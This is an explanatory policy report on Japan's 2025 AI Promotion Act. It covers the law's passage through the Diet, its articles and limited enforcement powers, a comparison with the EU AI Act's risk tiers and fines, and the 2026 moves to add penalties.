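# Japan's Diet debate on promoting AI instead of regulating it as the EU does

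## What was the Diet asked to pass, and how did it differ from the EU AI Act?

In the spring of 2025 Japan's parliament, the Diet, debated and passed the country's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, or the AI Promotion Act for short ("the bill" before the final vote on 28 May 2025). The law commits the government to promoting AI, creates a body under the prime minister to plan the work, and directs companies to cooperate. It has no penalties and does not sort uses of AI into risk levels with separate legal duties for each.

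The European Union had taken a different course a year earlier. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI according to the risk of its use, and companies that break them can be fined tens of millions of euros. Legal duties like these, backed by a sanction such as a fine or an order, are called binding obligations. Before the new Act, Japan had relied on soft law, meaning guidelines and principles that the government expects companies to follow but cannot punish them for ignoring. In *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*, a client note from the law firm White & Case, 矢倉, アルバグリ and colleagues (2026) give as examples the government's AI guidelines for businesses and the guiding principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative begun under Japan's 2023 presidency. In their view, the new Act continues that policy more than it changes it.

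The Diet minutes (国会会議録) are the primary record of the debate. The party votes and members' words below come from committee documents, party publications and press reports, not from the minutes.

### The bill's course through the Diet

A bill normally needs the approval of both chambers of the Diet, the House of Representatives (the lower house) and the House of Councillors (the upper house). In each chamber, a committee first questions ministers and officials, sometimes hears outside experts, and votes on the bill. The full chamber then votes in plenary session. The AI bill went to the Cabinet Committee of each chamber.

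A committee that approves a bill can also adopt a supplementary resolution (附帯決議), a list of requests to the government about how to carry out the law. The list has no legal force, but the responsible minister customarily promises to respect it. An opposition party can use it to put reservations on record while still voting for the bill.

The cabinet approved the bill and sent it to the Diet on 28 February 2025, according to 福岡 (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. Officials had based the bill on the Interim Report, which the government's expert panels had delivered 24 days earlier. The governing coalition of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and Komeito had lost its lower-house majority in the October 2024 election, and the largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), held 148 seats there. The government could no longer get important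 bills through the lower house without opposition help, as 立憲民主党's *国会レポート2025* (2025), the CDP's own account of the session, points out.

In the lower-house Cabinet Committee, the LDP, Komeito, the CDP and Nippon Ishin no Kai (the Japan Innovation Party) voted for the bill, while the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) and Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025).

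That committee vote very probably took place on 18 April, the date given by Japan Press Weekly in a report dated 20 April. The government's copy of the committee's supplementary resolution, 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), is dated 24 April, four days after that report. The full House of Representatives passed the bill on 24 April, so whoever prepared the government's copy most likely put the plenary date on the committee document.

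The JCP's objection in committee concerned weapons more than the choice between promotion and regulation. Before the vote, the party's Shiokawa Tetsuya pointed to the bill's description of AI as important for security, and to a Japanese-American agreement of December 2023 on joint AI research for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside fighter jets. He demanded a ban on AI in lethal weapons. Kiuchi Minoru, the minister of state for science and technology policy, replied that the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa found that too narrow and wanted the government to rule out any military use of AI.

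The CDP judged the provisions on risk insufficient but voted for the bill, attaching its concerns in a supplementary resolution. In one of the lower-house resolution's fifteen points, lawmakers asked the government to consider risk-based regulation if new dangers appear that existing law cannot handle.

The upper house considered the bill in a plenary session on 16 May and passed it on 28 May. The LDP, Komeito, the CDP, Nippon Ishin and the Democratic Party for the People voted in favour, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025), which does not name the opponents. Reports of the lower-house committee vote do not record how the Democratic Party for the People voted. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the basic plan and the new headquarters took effect on 1 September, the date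 given for full entry into force in a Cabinet Office briefing, 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025).

### What the 28 articles contain

The Act is short, and the government is the subject of most of its sentences. It is a basic law, a type of Japanese statute that sets principles, calls for a plan, creates government bodies and leaves detailed rules to other measures. Japan already had basic laws for science and technology and for the digital society, and Article 1 ties the new Act to both. The Diet did not change the bill's structure. 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案要綱*, the government's outline of the bill as submitted, matches the enacted law article by article.

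Article 2 defines AI-related technology very broadly, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. The bill imposes no fines, so it matters little if companies can't tell whether the definition covers them.

Article 3 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), the official English text, sets out the principles. Its aims include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, making the industry more competitive internationally, and taking a leading role in international cooperation. The fourth paragraph requires transparency and "other necessary measures" because AI used for wrongful ends or by inappropriate methods could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Article 3 does not specify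 how much transparency is required, or who must provide it to whom.

Articles 4 to 9 assign responsibilities to different groups. Research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8) are to "endeavor" to cooperate with government measures, while businesses (Article 7) "must cooperate". Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone who intends to use AI in their business, so it applies to a bank with a chatbot as well as to a model developer. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the business duty as one of endeavor too, but the enacted text is stronger. It is unclear how much the stronger wording adds, because the Act attaches no consequence to a refusal, and a company cannot tell from Article 7 what cooperation involves until the government adopts a measure.

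Two articles of the Act give the government its main means of influencing how companies behave. Article 13 requires it to draw up guidelines, in line with international norms, for developing and using AI appropriately. These guidelines are soft law because the Act does not require anyone to follow them.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. The state is to gather information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. Based on this work, it gives guidance and advice to companies and others, provides information, or takes other necessary measures. "Guidance" here means administrative guidance, in which a Japanese authority asks a business to act in a certain way but the request has no legal force.

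The Japan News described the result as authority to investigate AI businesses and disclose the names of companies that use generative AI for unscrupulous activities. But Article 16 does not mention publishing names, and it contains no power to enter premises, compel documents or order a company to stop. To name a company, the government would have to rely on the phrase about providing information or on the catch-all at the end. Both readings are possible, but the company could contest them.

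The other basic measures, in Articles 11 to 17, support research from basic science to practical use, shared computing facilities and datasets, training, public education, and Japan's participation in writing international norms. Article 18 requires the government to adopt an AI basic plan that sets out its policy and the measures it will take. The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan and the cabinet decides on it.

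Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all other ministers are members. Article 25 lets it request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may also ask anyone else, including private companies, to cooperate where it finds this "particularly necessary". Its first meeting, on 12 September 2025, lasted twenty minutes, according to the headquarters' own summary (人工知能戦略本部, 2025).

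Finally, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it finds this necessary. The clause sets no deadline, but it means the government can propose stricter rules to the Diet without abandoning the Act's overall scheme.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU law resembles product safety legislation in that a maker has to meet conditions before putting a product on the market. The conditions depend on what the product is for. The Future of Privacy Forum counts four levels of risk, and ordinary office software can illustrate all of them.

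The EU AI Act bans uses whose risk the EU considers unacceptable, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. High-risk uses are legal but carry most of the law's duties, which fall on the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Limited-risk uses mainly face transparency duties. For example, a company chatbot has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. All other uses, such as spam filters, face no specific duties under the risk scheme.

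General-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on, do not fit this scheme well because their makers cannot know every use in advance, so the EU gave them separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

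The EU AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice is EUR 35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is EUR 15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and EUR 7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect information. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

### A hiring tool under both laws

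Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications and gives the employer a ranked list. If the software was trained on past hiring decisions, it may mark down women or older applicants for reasons that neither the employer nor the applicant can detect.

In the EU this is a high-risk system, because Annex III of the EU AI Act lists tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The law has an exception for systems that do only narrow preparatory work, but a tool that profiles individuals cannot use it. The maker must run a risk management process for as long as the product is in use and examine the training data for bias. It has to write technical documentation and build the software so that it keeps logs and a human can oversee it. Accuracy and cybersecurity have to meet an appropriate standard as well. The employer must assign someone competent to oversee the tool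 and must inform applicants that it is in use. (The EU has since postponed these high-risk duties.)

Before selling a recruitment tool, the maker must assess its compliance internally, with no outside inspector. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The European procedure is therefore less of a licensing system than its reputation might suggest. Later, a national market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, order the maker to correct a fault, or take the product off the market. It can also seek a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a maker with a turnover of EUR 2 billion is EUR 60 million.

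Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the same maker does not have to file or register anything, or carry out an assessment before the sale. Article 7 does require it to cooperate with government measures. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter for companies, describes this as the only article that in substance addresses them, but warns them not to conclude that they need not act. The headquarters adopted the Article 13 guideline on 19 December 2025, and together with the government's older guidelines for AI businesses, it forms the working standard of conduct. A careful maker would follow that standard and test its tool for bias, but a maker could skip the test without breaching a binding obligation in the Act.

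No authority is responsible for inspecting the tool. If rejected applicants complained and the case drew attention, the government could analyse it under Article 16 and advise the maker to fix the software. If the maker refused, the government could not use the Act to order a fix or impose a fine. Future of Privacy Forum expects naming companies to be a real deterrent in Japan, where firms care a great deal about their reputation. That is a prediction about business culture, and the text of Article 16 does not settle whether the government may name companies.

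Other Japanese laws would still apply. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment whether a person or a program sorts the applicants, and the data protection law covers their personal information. The government built the bill on that assumption, and its one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, presents the new law as working alongside existing ones. The EU law requires the software's maker to check for bias before anyone applies for a job and to keep records that an authority can read afterwards. But in Japan someone must first suspect discrimination, and the AI Promotion Act gives that person no right to see how the software reached its score.

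## Why did the government choose promotion over binding rules?

In broad terms, the government argued that Japan invests little in AI, that few people there use it, and that much of the harm people can do with it is already illegal. It also argued that the technology changes faster than a legislature can write rules for it, and that heavy legal duties would make Japanese companies hesitate to build anything new. It concluded that it should start with guidelines, watch how companies and the public use AI, and create binding obligations only for dangers that companies will not handle on their own.

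Most of these steps appear in the February 2025 Interim Report (中間とりまとめ) by two expert panels, the AI Strategy Council and the AI Policy Study Group. Kiuchi told the Council on 2 June that he had based the bill on that report, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the official summary of the meeting. The order of events was less straightforward than his account suggests.

### The bill before the report

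The Study Group first met in August 2024, and one of its tasks was to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. That August and September it heard fifteen witnesses, nine of which were companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. The others were two professors, a lawyer, the city of Kobe and two technical bodies. No witness spoke on behalf of consumers, artists or writers, although an association of consumer advisers had a seat on the Study Group.

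The group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a draft of the Interim Report. By then Cabinet Office officials were well into drafting the bill. In November 2024 they had written a briefing paper to explain it to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which must check a bill's legal form before the cabinet approves it. They had already titled it a law to promote AI research, development and use. They planned a set of principles, basic measures, a strategy and a headquarters, with blank circles for the names of the last two.

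The hearings may well have influenced the officials, who could draw on what witnesses had told the Study Group. But the officials had settled on a promotion law before the panels had a draft report to discuss, so it makes more sense to read the Interim Report as a public argument for that choice than as the source of it.

In a longer paper for the Bureau in January 2025, the officials explained why Japan needed a new statute. The basic law on science covered only research, the basic law on the digital society covered only the use of information, and neither dealt with national security. The officials wrote that AI moves from the laboratory to the market so quickly that one body has to plan the whole process. They modeled the statute on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which also runs from research to practical use. They did not weigh the EU's approach as an alternative when they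 explained why the bill was needed.

### Japan's lag in investment and use

The government's one-page summary of the bill begins with the claim that Japan is behind in developing and using AI. The figures below all come from that page. The government took the investment totals from Stanford University's AI Index, the usage rates from a Japanese communications ministry survey, and the opinion figures from a survey by the accounting firm KPMG.

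| | Japan | US | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2023 | $0.7 billion (12th in the world) | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | not given |
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules and laws make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

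American private investment in AI was nearly a hundred times Japan's. Regulation cannot have caused this gap, because Japan had no AI statute.

The officials blamed the low rate of use on worries about copyright and other risks, and on people not knowing what AI was good for. Shoji Watanabe's *AIの現状と課題* (2025), a set of slides that includes personal views, lists seven causes for the lag in development, none of them regulation: too little investment, too few skilled people, failed attempts to concentrate resources, weak systems thinking, the language, a shortage of training data, and Japanese caution.

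The government could argue that a country so far behind can't take on another burden, without claiming that rules had caused the lag. That is a reasonable worry, but the figures don't measure how large the burden would be. The German numbers are not evidence for either side, because the ministry collected them before the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. The investment figures do support the other half of the bill, the articles on shared computing facilities, datasets and training, because those articles deal with causes that Watanabe and the officials named.

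### What the public's anxiety supports

The government's second reason for the bill was public anxiety. 福岡, who commented on the bill and was also a member of the Study Group, notes that the government took this anxiety to mean that Japan needed some rules and safeguards.

The 13% figure was the lowest among the 17 countries in KPMG's survey, which covered about a thousand people in each. The 77% figure is less unusual than the government's summary makes it look. Japan ranks first among the four countries on that page, but the Interim Report says it was in the middle of all 17.

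Someone who wanted a law like the EU's could equally cite both numbers, because if only 13% of people think that current law makes AI safe, and 77% want regulation, the obvious response is to regulate. Other surveys in the Interim Report also support this argument. In one, 66% of 4,000 respondents wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against AI misuse and crime, the most common request. Another covered 620 people who were undecided about generative AI or did not want to use it. Asked what would change their minds, 22% chose a system for monitoring and auditing its use, and the same share chose rules on privacy and data leaks.

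The officials partly answered this in their January paper, arguing that anxiety matters because it keeps people from using AI. They cited a 2024 survey in which more than half of those who did not want to use AI in future, or felt unable to, gave concerns such as accuracy, safety, privacy or fairness as a reason. In an opinion poll from the same year, about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious, while about 70% of those who had not were more anxious than hopeful. The officials concluded that the government had to reassure people in order to spread the technology. For this reason, the bill included a principle on transparency, which they said might involve measures such as putting watermarks on AI output and keeping personal information out of training data.

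So the officials treated safety as a way to promote AI, and the minister, Kiuchi, continued to do so after the bill passed. In slides from July 2025, he listed fraud, leaks, cyberattacks and disinformation among AI's risks, and presented dealing with them as necessary for Japan's AI industry to be competitive.

This reasoning does not show that guidelines are better than binding rules. If fear holds people back, enforceable rules might reassure them more. The poll also does not establish that fear is the cause. Hopeful people may be the ones who try AI, or trying it may make them hopeful. Nor does trust in the law closely match AI use in the government's table. Germans were more confident than Americans that current law made AI safe, but fewer of them used it. Four countries are too few to be conclusive, but they give little support to the idea that a lack of reassurance held back AI use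 in Japan.

### How much existing law covers

The panels listed fourteen kinds of AI risk and found at least one relevant existing law for thirteen. They wrote "none" for the remaining one, the loss of control over an AI with human-level ability across many tasks. They also described three crimes that existing law covered. In one, someone put celebrities' faces on performers in sexual videos, which fell under defamation and copyright law. The others were a computer virus written with generative AI and a fraud in which the culprit used AI to invent a woman and obtain money.

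Kiuchi used the same reasoning in the upper-house Cabinet Committee on 27 May, the day before the final vote. Takeya Toshiko of Komeito, one of the governing parties, asked whether the bill contained measures against AI-generated child pornography and private sexual images. Kiuchi answered that the government would first use the Criminal Code and the laws on child pornography and revenge porn, according to 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a page on an unofficial site that quotes the minutes. He said that where those laws were hard to apply and people's rights were at risk, the government would investigate under Article 16 and offer guidance, advice and information, but he did not promise a new prohibition.

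This argument is strong for deliberate crimes, because fraud is illegal whether or not the culprit used a chatbot, and a separate AI offence would add little. It is much weaker for harm that nobody intends. The panels' example of harmful interaction between people and AI was someone who becomes absorbed in conversations with a machine, loses hope and dies by suicide. The only law they listed for this was the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, which directs public policy and sets no safety standard for chatbots. For bias, they listed labour and anti-discrimination laws, among others. But elsewhere in the Interim Report they acknowledged concern about unsuitable AI being used to screen job applicants, and asked the government to find out what was happening. The panels had found laws related to each subject, but they mostly left for later the question of whether those laws prevented the harm.

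### Speed and the fear of over-compliance

The panels then compared penalties with guidelines. Penalties let an authority compel a company, they wrote, but a rule that limits people's rights has to be precise, and working out its scope takes time. Officials can revise guidelines quickly but have to rely on companies' goodwill. The panels also saw some value in a statute without penalties, the kind the Diet passed, because writing companies' responsibilities into law can by itself influence them.

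The panels cited an example of a rule going out of date. The EU and the United States had used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models should face extra duties, but the panels pointed out that developers had since built highly capable models without depending on scale. This is a good argument against fixing a number in a statute, but the duty itself can still be written into law if a ministry is allowed to revise the threshold. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power.

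In their January paper, the officials used the speed of AI to argue for central planning and warned that products could reach the public before anyone understood the risks. One could conclude from that warning that companies should test their products before release, as the EU requires for high-risk systems.

The panels' most distinctively Japanese argument was that the country's companies have a reputation for taking the law seriously, so a new regulation might make them hold back research and services more than it required. Because AI develops so quickly, the panels wrote, Japan could then lose its competitiveness. They cited no study and no company that had shelved a product for this reason. The worry is still plausible, particularly where a law is vague, and the panels asked that any future regulation make clear what companies may and may not do.

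岡田, a lawyer on the Strategy Council, argued to its members in *法制度の観点を中心とした論点整理ペーパー* (2023) that well-designed binding rules can make business more predictable. 岡田 called choosing between hard and soft law unproductive, but accepted that rules in a changing field easily become outdated and can obstruct innovation. The Interim Report keeps the idea of combining laws and guidelines, but it gives much more space to the danger of deterring companies than to the benefit of certainty.

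The panels' argument about Japanese companies' caution toward the law also has little bearing on duties for the developers of the most capable models. The panels noted that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan, and they wanted any system to cover those companies too, so these duties would have fallen mainly on foreign firms. Japanese firms that build on the models might still have faced higher prices or later releases, but the panels did not make that separate argument.

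### When new rules become necessary

The panels wanted to confine regulation to problems that companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve. They asked the government to consider rules in proportion to the danger where AI threatened life, property or national security. They left it to the ministries concerned to deal with the use of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not say what evidence would show that voluntary efforts had failed, so a government can indefinitely postpone the decision to regulate.

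The lower-house Cabinet Committee shared some of the government's priorities. In its supplementary resolution, it asked the government to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI, not only to minimising risk, when writing the plan and the guidelines.

The government moved to revisit the law sooner than the bill's wording suggested. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a second AI basic plan and committed to reviewing the AI Promotion Act actively and continuously, as One Asia Lawyers report. On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the state, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The draft would also let the state issue orders backed by penalties. A week later the group had an outline aimed at AI that people could misuse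 for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. The outline covered foreign providers and limited penalties to companies that ignore an order or a demand for a report, 日本時事新聞 reported.

On 27 November, eighteen months after the final vote on the original bill, a government AI strategy panel outlined a draft amendment that would strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) cites the technology's rapid advance as background, though in February 2025 the panels had treated that speed as a reason for guidelines.

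The government can fairly reply that it is following its stated plan to start with guidelines and then add narrow rules for a serious danger. It would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger in 2025, because the panels' Interim Report named both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

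## Could a law without penalties deal with harm?

Article 7 of the bill required businesses to cooperate with the government but set no penalty for refusing. Lawmakers worried that companies, especially foreign ones, could ignore this duty. One member asked what the bill would do about sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), and another objected that it did not rule out military use.

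### The duty to cooperate

The government had decided against penalties before it sent the bill to the Diet. Officials described their plan on 20 January 2025, according to Jiji Press's *悪質事業者名を公表* (2025). The state would investigate serious cases that the Criminal Code and other existing laws could not handle, such as AI that criminals might use for fraud or that might encourage discrimination. It would advise the business directly and could then publish its name to warn users. The plan included no penalties or orders to improve.

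Officials therefore meant to name companies, although Article 16 does not mention doing so. If a company contested being named, the government could cite that intention as evidence that "providing information" was supposed to include naming. The company could reply that officials had planned an explicit power and then left it out.

In its March editorial *AI Bill* (2025), The Japan News, the Yomiuri Shimbun's English edition, urged the governing and opposition parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective. The Diet did not change the text and instead expressed its doubts in the supplementary resolutions.

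The lower-house committee asked the government not to burden companies too heavily when investigating them or demand too much disclosure. It also asked the government to consider effective measures against companies that ignore its guidance where a serious risk might arise. These requests are hard to combine. The upper-house committee's resolution, dated 27 May, separated them, dropped the condition about serious risk from the second, and added foreign companies to it. Both committees had approved a system based on guidance while asking the government to work out what to do when guidance failed.

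### A foreign provider that refuses

The government said that the same duty and procedure would apply to foreign companies. Article 7 makes no exception for providers based abroad, but difficulty arises when such a provider does not reply.

Suppose a company with no office in Japan sells an app that copies voices, and fraudsters use it to imitate their victims' relatives. The police can pursue the fraudsters under the Criminal Code, but the company can keep selling the app. The government opens an investigation under Article 16 and asks the company how it checks that people have agreed to have their voices copied, but the company does not answer. Officials can still interview victims and study the app, but they cannot fine the company for not answering or compel it to hand over documents.

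Officials then advise the company to add a consent check, and it ignores the advice. They warn the public about the app by name, assuming Article 16 allows this. Some honest customers may leave, but the fraudsters have no reason to, and the warning may even lead other fraudsters to the app. The Act gives the state no further powers. The government could ask app stores to remove it, but this too would only be a request. The government would need a different law to order a change or block the service.

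Penalties would not fully solve this problem, because Japan would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no property or staff there. They would matter more to the large foreign providers, which have subsidiaries in Japan and could lose customers there. A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the Act in October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, one view at the group's first meeting was that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would mostly burden Japanese companies. SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, made the same point to the group in November.

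### The Grok case

The government faced a case of this kind in January 2026, less than eight months after the final vote. People were using Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's social network X, to sexualise photographs of real people. On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Onoda Kimi, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp for immediate improvements and had received no response. Onoda promised to examine all options, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

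The government had also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem, and said it might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act if it saw no improvement, according to a Kyodo report carried by the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2026). X would have been no more obliged to follow the guidance than the request. A formal warning would also have added little publicity, because Onoda had already named the company at a press conference and X was by then facing criticism in several countries.

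X changed the tool, but it is hard to credit Japan with the change. Grok's developer, xAI, said late on 14 January that it had stopped users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, as The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) notes. Two days earlier, Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), had opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows it to fine companies. Onoda was still waiting for an answer two days after xAI's announcement.

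Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. Japan could ask X the same question under Article 16, but X could decline to answer. Japanese users may well have benefited from the pressure other countries put on the company, but the Japanese government could not count on such pressure if other regulators were slower or less interested.

### Investigations without cooperation

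Government advisers disagreed at first about whether the Act was too weak or the government was using it too little. At an expert panel in April 2026, Ikegai Naoto, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, pointed out that information gathering under Article 16 was voluntary. Ikegai said the government needed to make its guidance more effective as AI became part of the country's infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the meeting. The lawyer Okada Jun, who had argued in 2023 that well-designed binding rules can help business, wanted the government to use its existing investigative powers quickly against malicious infringements of rights.

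Both later joined the seven-member working group on the Act. The record of its first meeting, on 28 October, does not attribute comments to individuals. One view was that voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law.

Another comment was that it was unclear whether the state could use Article 16 to seek reports when harm was only a risk, because the article provides for analyzing cases in which someone's rights have already been infringed. Kiuchi had assumed in committee that a risk was enough. The article also covers general information on how companies develop and use AI, which gives the government some room to act early. But a company that wanted to refuse could cite the wording about infringement.

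On 18 November the group had an outline that confirmed the first objection. 日本時事新聞 reported that some businesses had not cooperated with state investigations under Article 16. The outline does not identify the businesses or the investigations, or give the number of businesses that did cooperate, so it cannot show whether foreign companies cooperated less or whether refusal was common. But even a few refusals are a serious problem for a voluntary system, because the companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

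### Sexual deepfakes

When Takeya Toshiko of Komeito asked about AI-generated sexual images, Kiuchi pointed to existing criminal laws and Article 16 but named no new preventive measure. As 国会まるごとナビ points out, his reply also left open how soon an image should be removed after a victim complains and what findings would lead the government to propose a new law.

In its resolution on the same day, the upper-house committee asked the government to enforce existing laws strictly against deepfake pornography, especially when it used images of children, and to protect the victims. It also called for stronger requests to website operators to delete illegal material, a lighter burden on victims who file criminal complaints, and education to prevent such cases. The lower-house committee had made a shorter version of the request, which left out the help for complainants and the education. Both committees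 also asked the government to consider how to make its measures more effective.

Apart from education, these measures mostly apply after someone has made an image, and they target the person who made it or the website that hosts it. The committees did not ask for a rule against supplying an app designed to make such images.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban is part of the EU AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If the EU enforces it like the Act's other bans, a company that breaks it could face the Act's highest fines.

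This matters when a teenager uses such an app on a classmate's photograph. In Japan, the police may be able to act against the teenager, and the government can advise the app's provider. In the EU, the authorities can act against the provider for supplying the app, even if nobody identifies the teenager. The ban is only days old, so it is too early to know how well it works against providers outside the EU.

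The EU added the ban to its 2024 AI Act through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban therefore does not show that the EU had foreseen the problem when it passed the Act. When the European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok in January, it used the EU's separate law on online platforms to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of introducing the tool, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

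This history partly supports the Japanese panels' warning that AI changes faster than legislation. But the EU's amendment also shows that a legislature can respond by banning one kind of product. Such a narrow ban need not burden companies that make other products, so the panels' fear of deterring cautious Japanese firms is a weak argument against it.

### Military use

Shiokawa Tetsuya, a Communist member, argued in the lower-house committee that Japan was already moving toward AI weapons. Fines for companies would not have addressed his objection, because he was concerned with what the state might do with AI.

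Shiokawa's main example was Japan's joint research with the United States on unmanned aircraft. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a major defence contractor, had presented a concept for unmanned aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Shiokawa said that an armed drone linked to a fighter was a dangerous development. Kegoya Masanori, a Defence Ministry official, replied that the ministry had not yet decided what the aircraft would be able to do.

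Shiokawa then raised the example of a drone that the US Air Force had designated a "fighter" in March 2025. He said its AI pilot selected targets and carried out other tasks by itself, supposedly under rough human instructions. Japan Press Weekly reported that he said Japan could not accept joint development of such technology because Article 9 of its constitution renounces war.

Kiuchi's assurance that Japan would not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons did not cover this example. If a person gives a drone a general instruction and the AI picks the target, the government could say the weapon is not fully autonomous. Shiokawa recognized this and said the issue was wider than the line between full and partial autonomy. But he demanded that the government rule out all military use, which would also have excluded uses such as maintenance planning that raise few of the same concerns.

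The government dealt with military use of AI outside the bill. A week before the committee vote, it submitted a Foreign Ministry paper on the subject to the United Nations. The paper calls for weighing humanitarian and security considerations together. It favours realistic and practical steps toward responsible use, a position much closer to Kiuchi's than to Shiokawa's.

In June 2025, after the Act had passed, the Defence Ministry issued a guideline for research on equipment that uses AI. The guideline was meant partly to encourage the use of AI in defence equipment by making the rules predictable for companies. Under it, projects should comply with international and domestic law and be consistent with international discussions on keeping humans appropriately involved. The ministry's summary lists research on AI for unmanned aircraft that runs until fiscal 2027.

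The guideline addresses part of Shiokawa's concern, since its provisions on human involvement are not limited to fully autonomous weapons. But the ministry wrote it for its own projects and can revise it without a vote in the Diet. Neither committee asked for limits on military AI in its resolution.

### What else the committees requested

The lower-house resolution has fifteen points and the upper-house one has twenty, many of them nearly identical. In the first point of each, the committees asked the government to respect human dignity and promote research on AI alignment, which they described as making AI work in line with human ethics, values and purposes. They did not ask that companies demonstrate alignment before releasing a model.

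The upper house also repeated the lower house's request to weigh AI's benefits along with its risks. Other points concerned Japanese-language models, training, investment, copyright and a body of outside experts to advise the new headquarters. The upper house added requests on jobs and the effects of data centres on their neighbours. It also wanted more research on technology that reduces discrimination and false information.

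None of these requests binds the government, and the committees worded the most demanding ones cautiously. For example, they asked the government to consider effective measures for companies that ignore guidance, and then to take any steps it finds necessary. The government could comply by considering the matter and deciding that no steps are necessary.

Some later government actions nevertheless matched the resolutions. The government set up the expert panel in 2025. Both committees had asked for constant review (不断の見直し) of the Act, the basic plan and the guidelines, and the government used the same phrase when it promised review in the second basic plan of July 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers. The firm describes the present rules as an intermediate stage. The shared wording does not prove that the resolutions caused the promise, because the Act already required a review and AI was advancing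 quickly.

### What the review would change

The plan set no date for new rules, but the working group first met about three months later. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act and related rules. The group then heard differing views from six companies. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for those building the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a model's release.

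The safety duties and penalty-backed orders in the November outline would give the state more options when a company refuses to cooperate. Providers would have to report serious harm, and the state could recommend changes before ordering them. The duties would apply to a foreign service if people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The working group also wants a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, the government-backed body that evaluates models.

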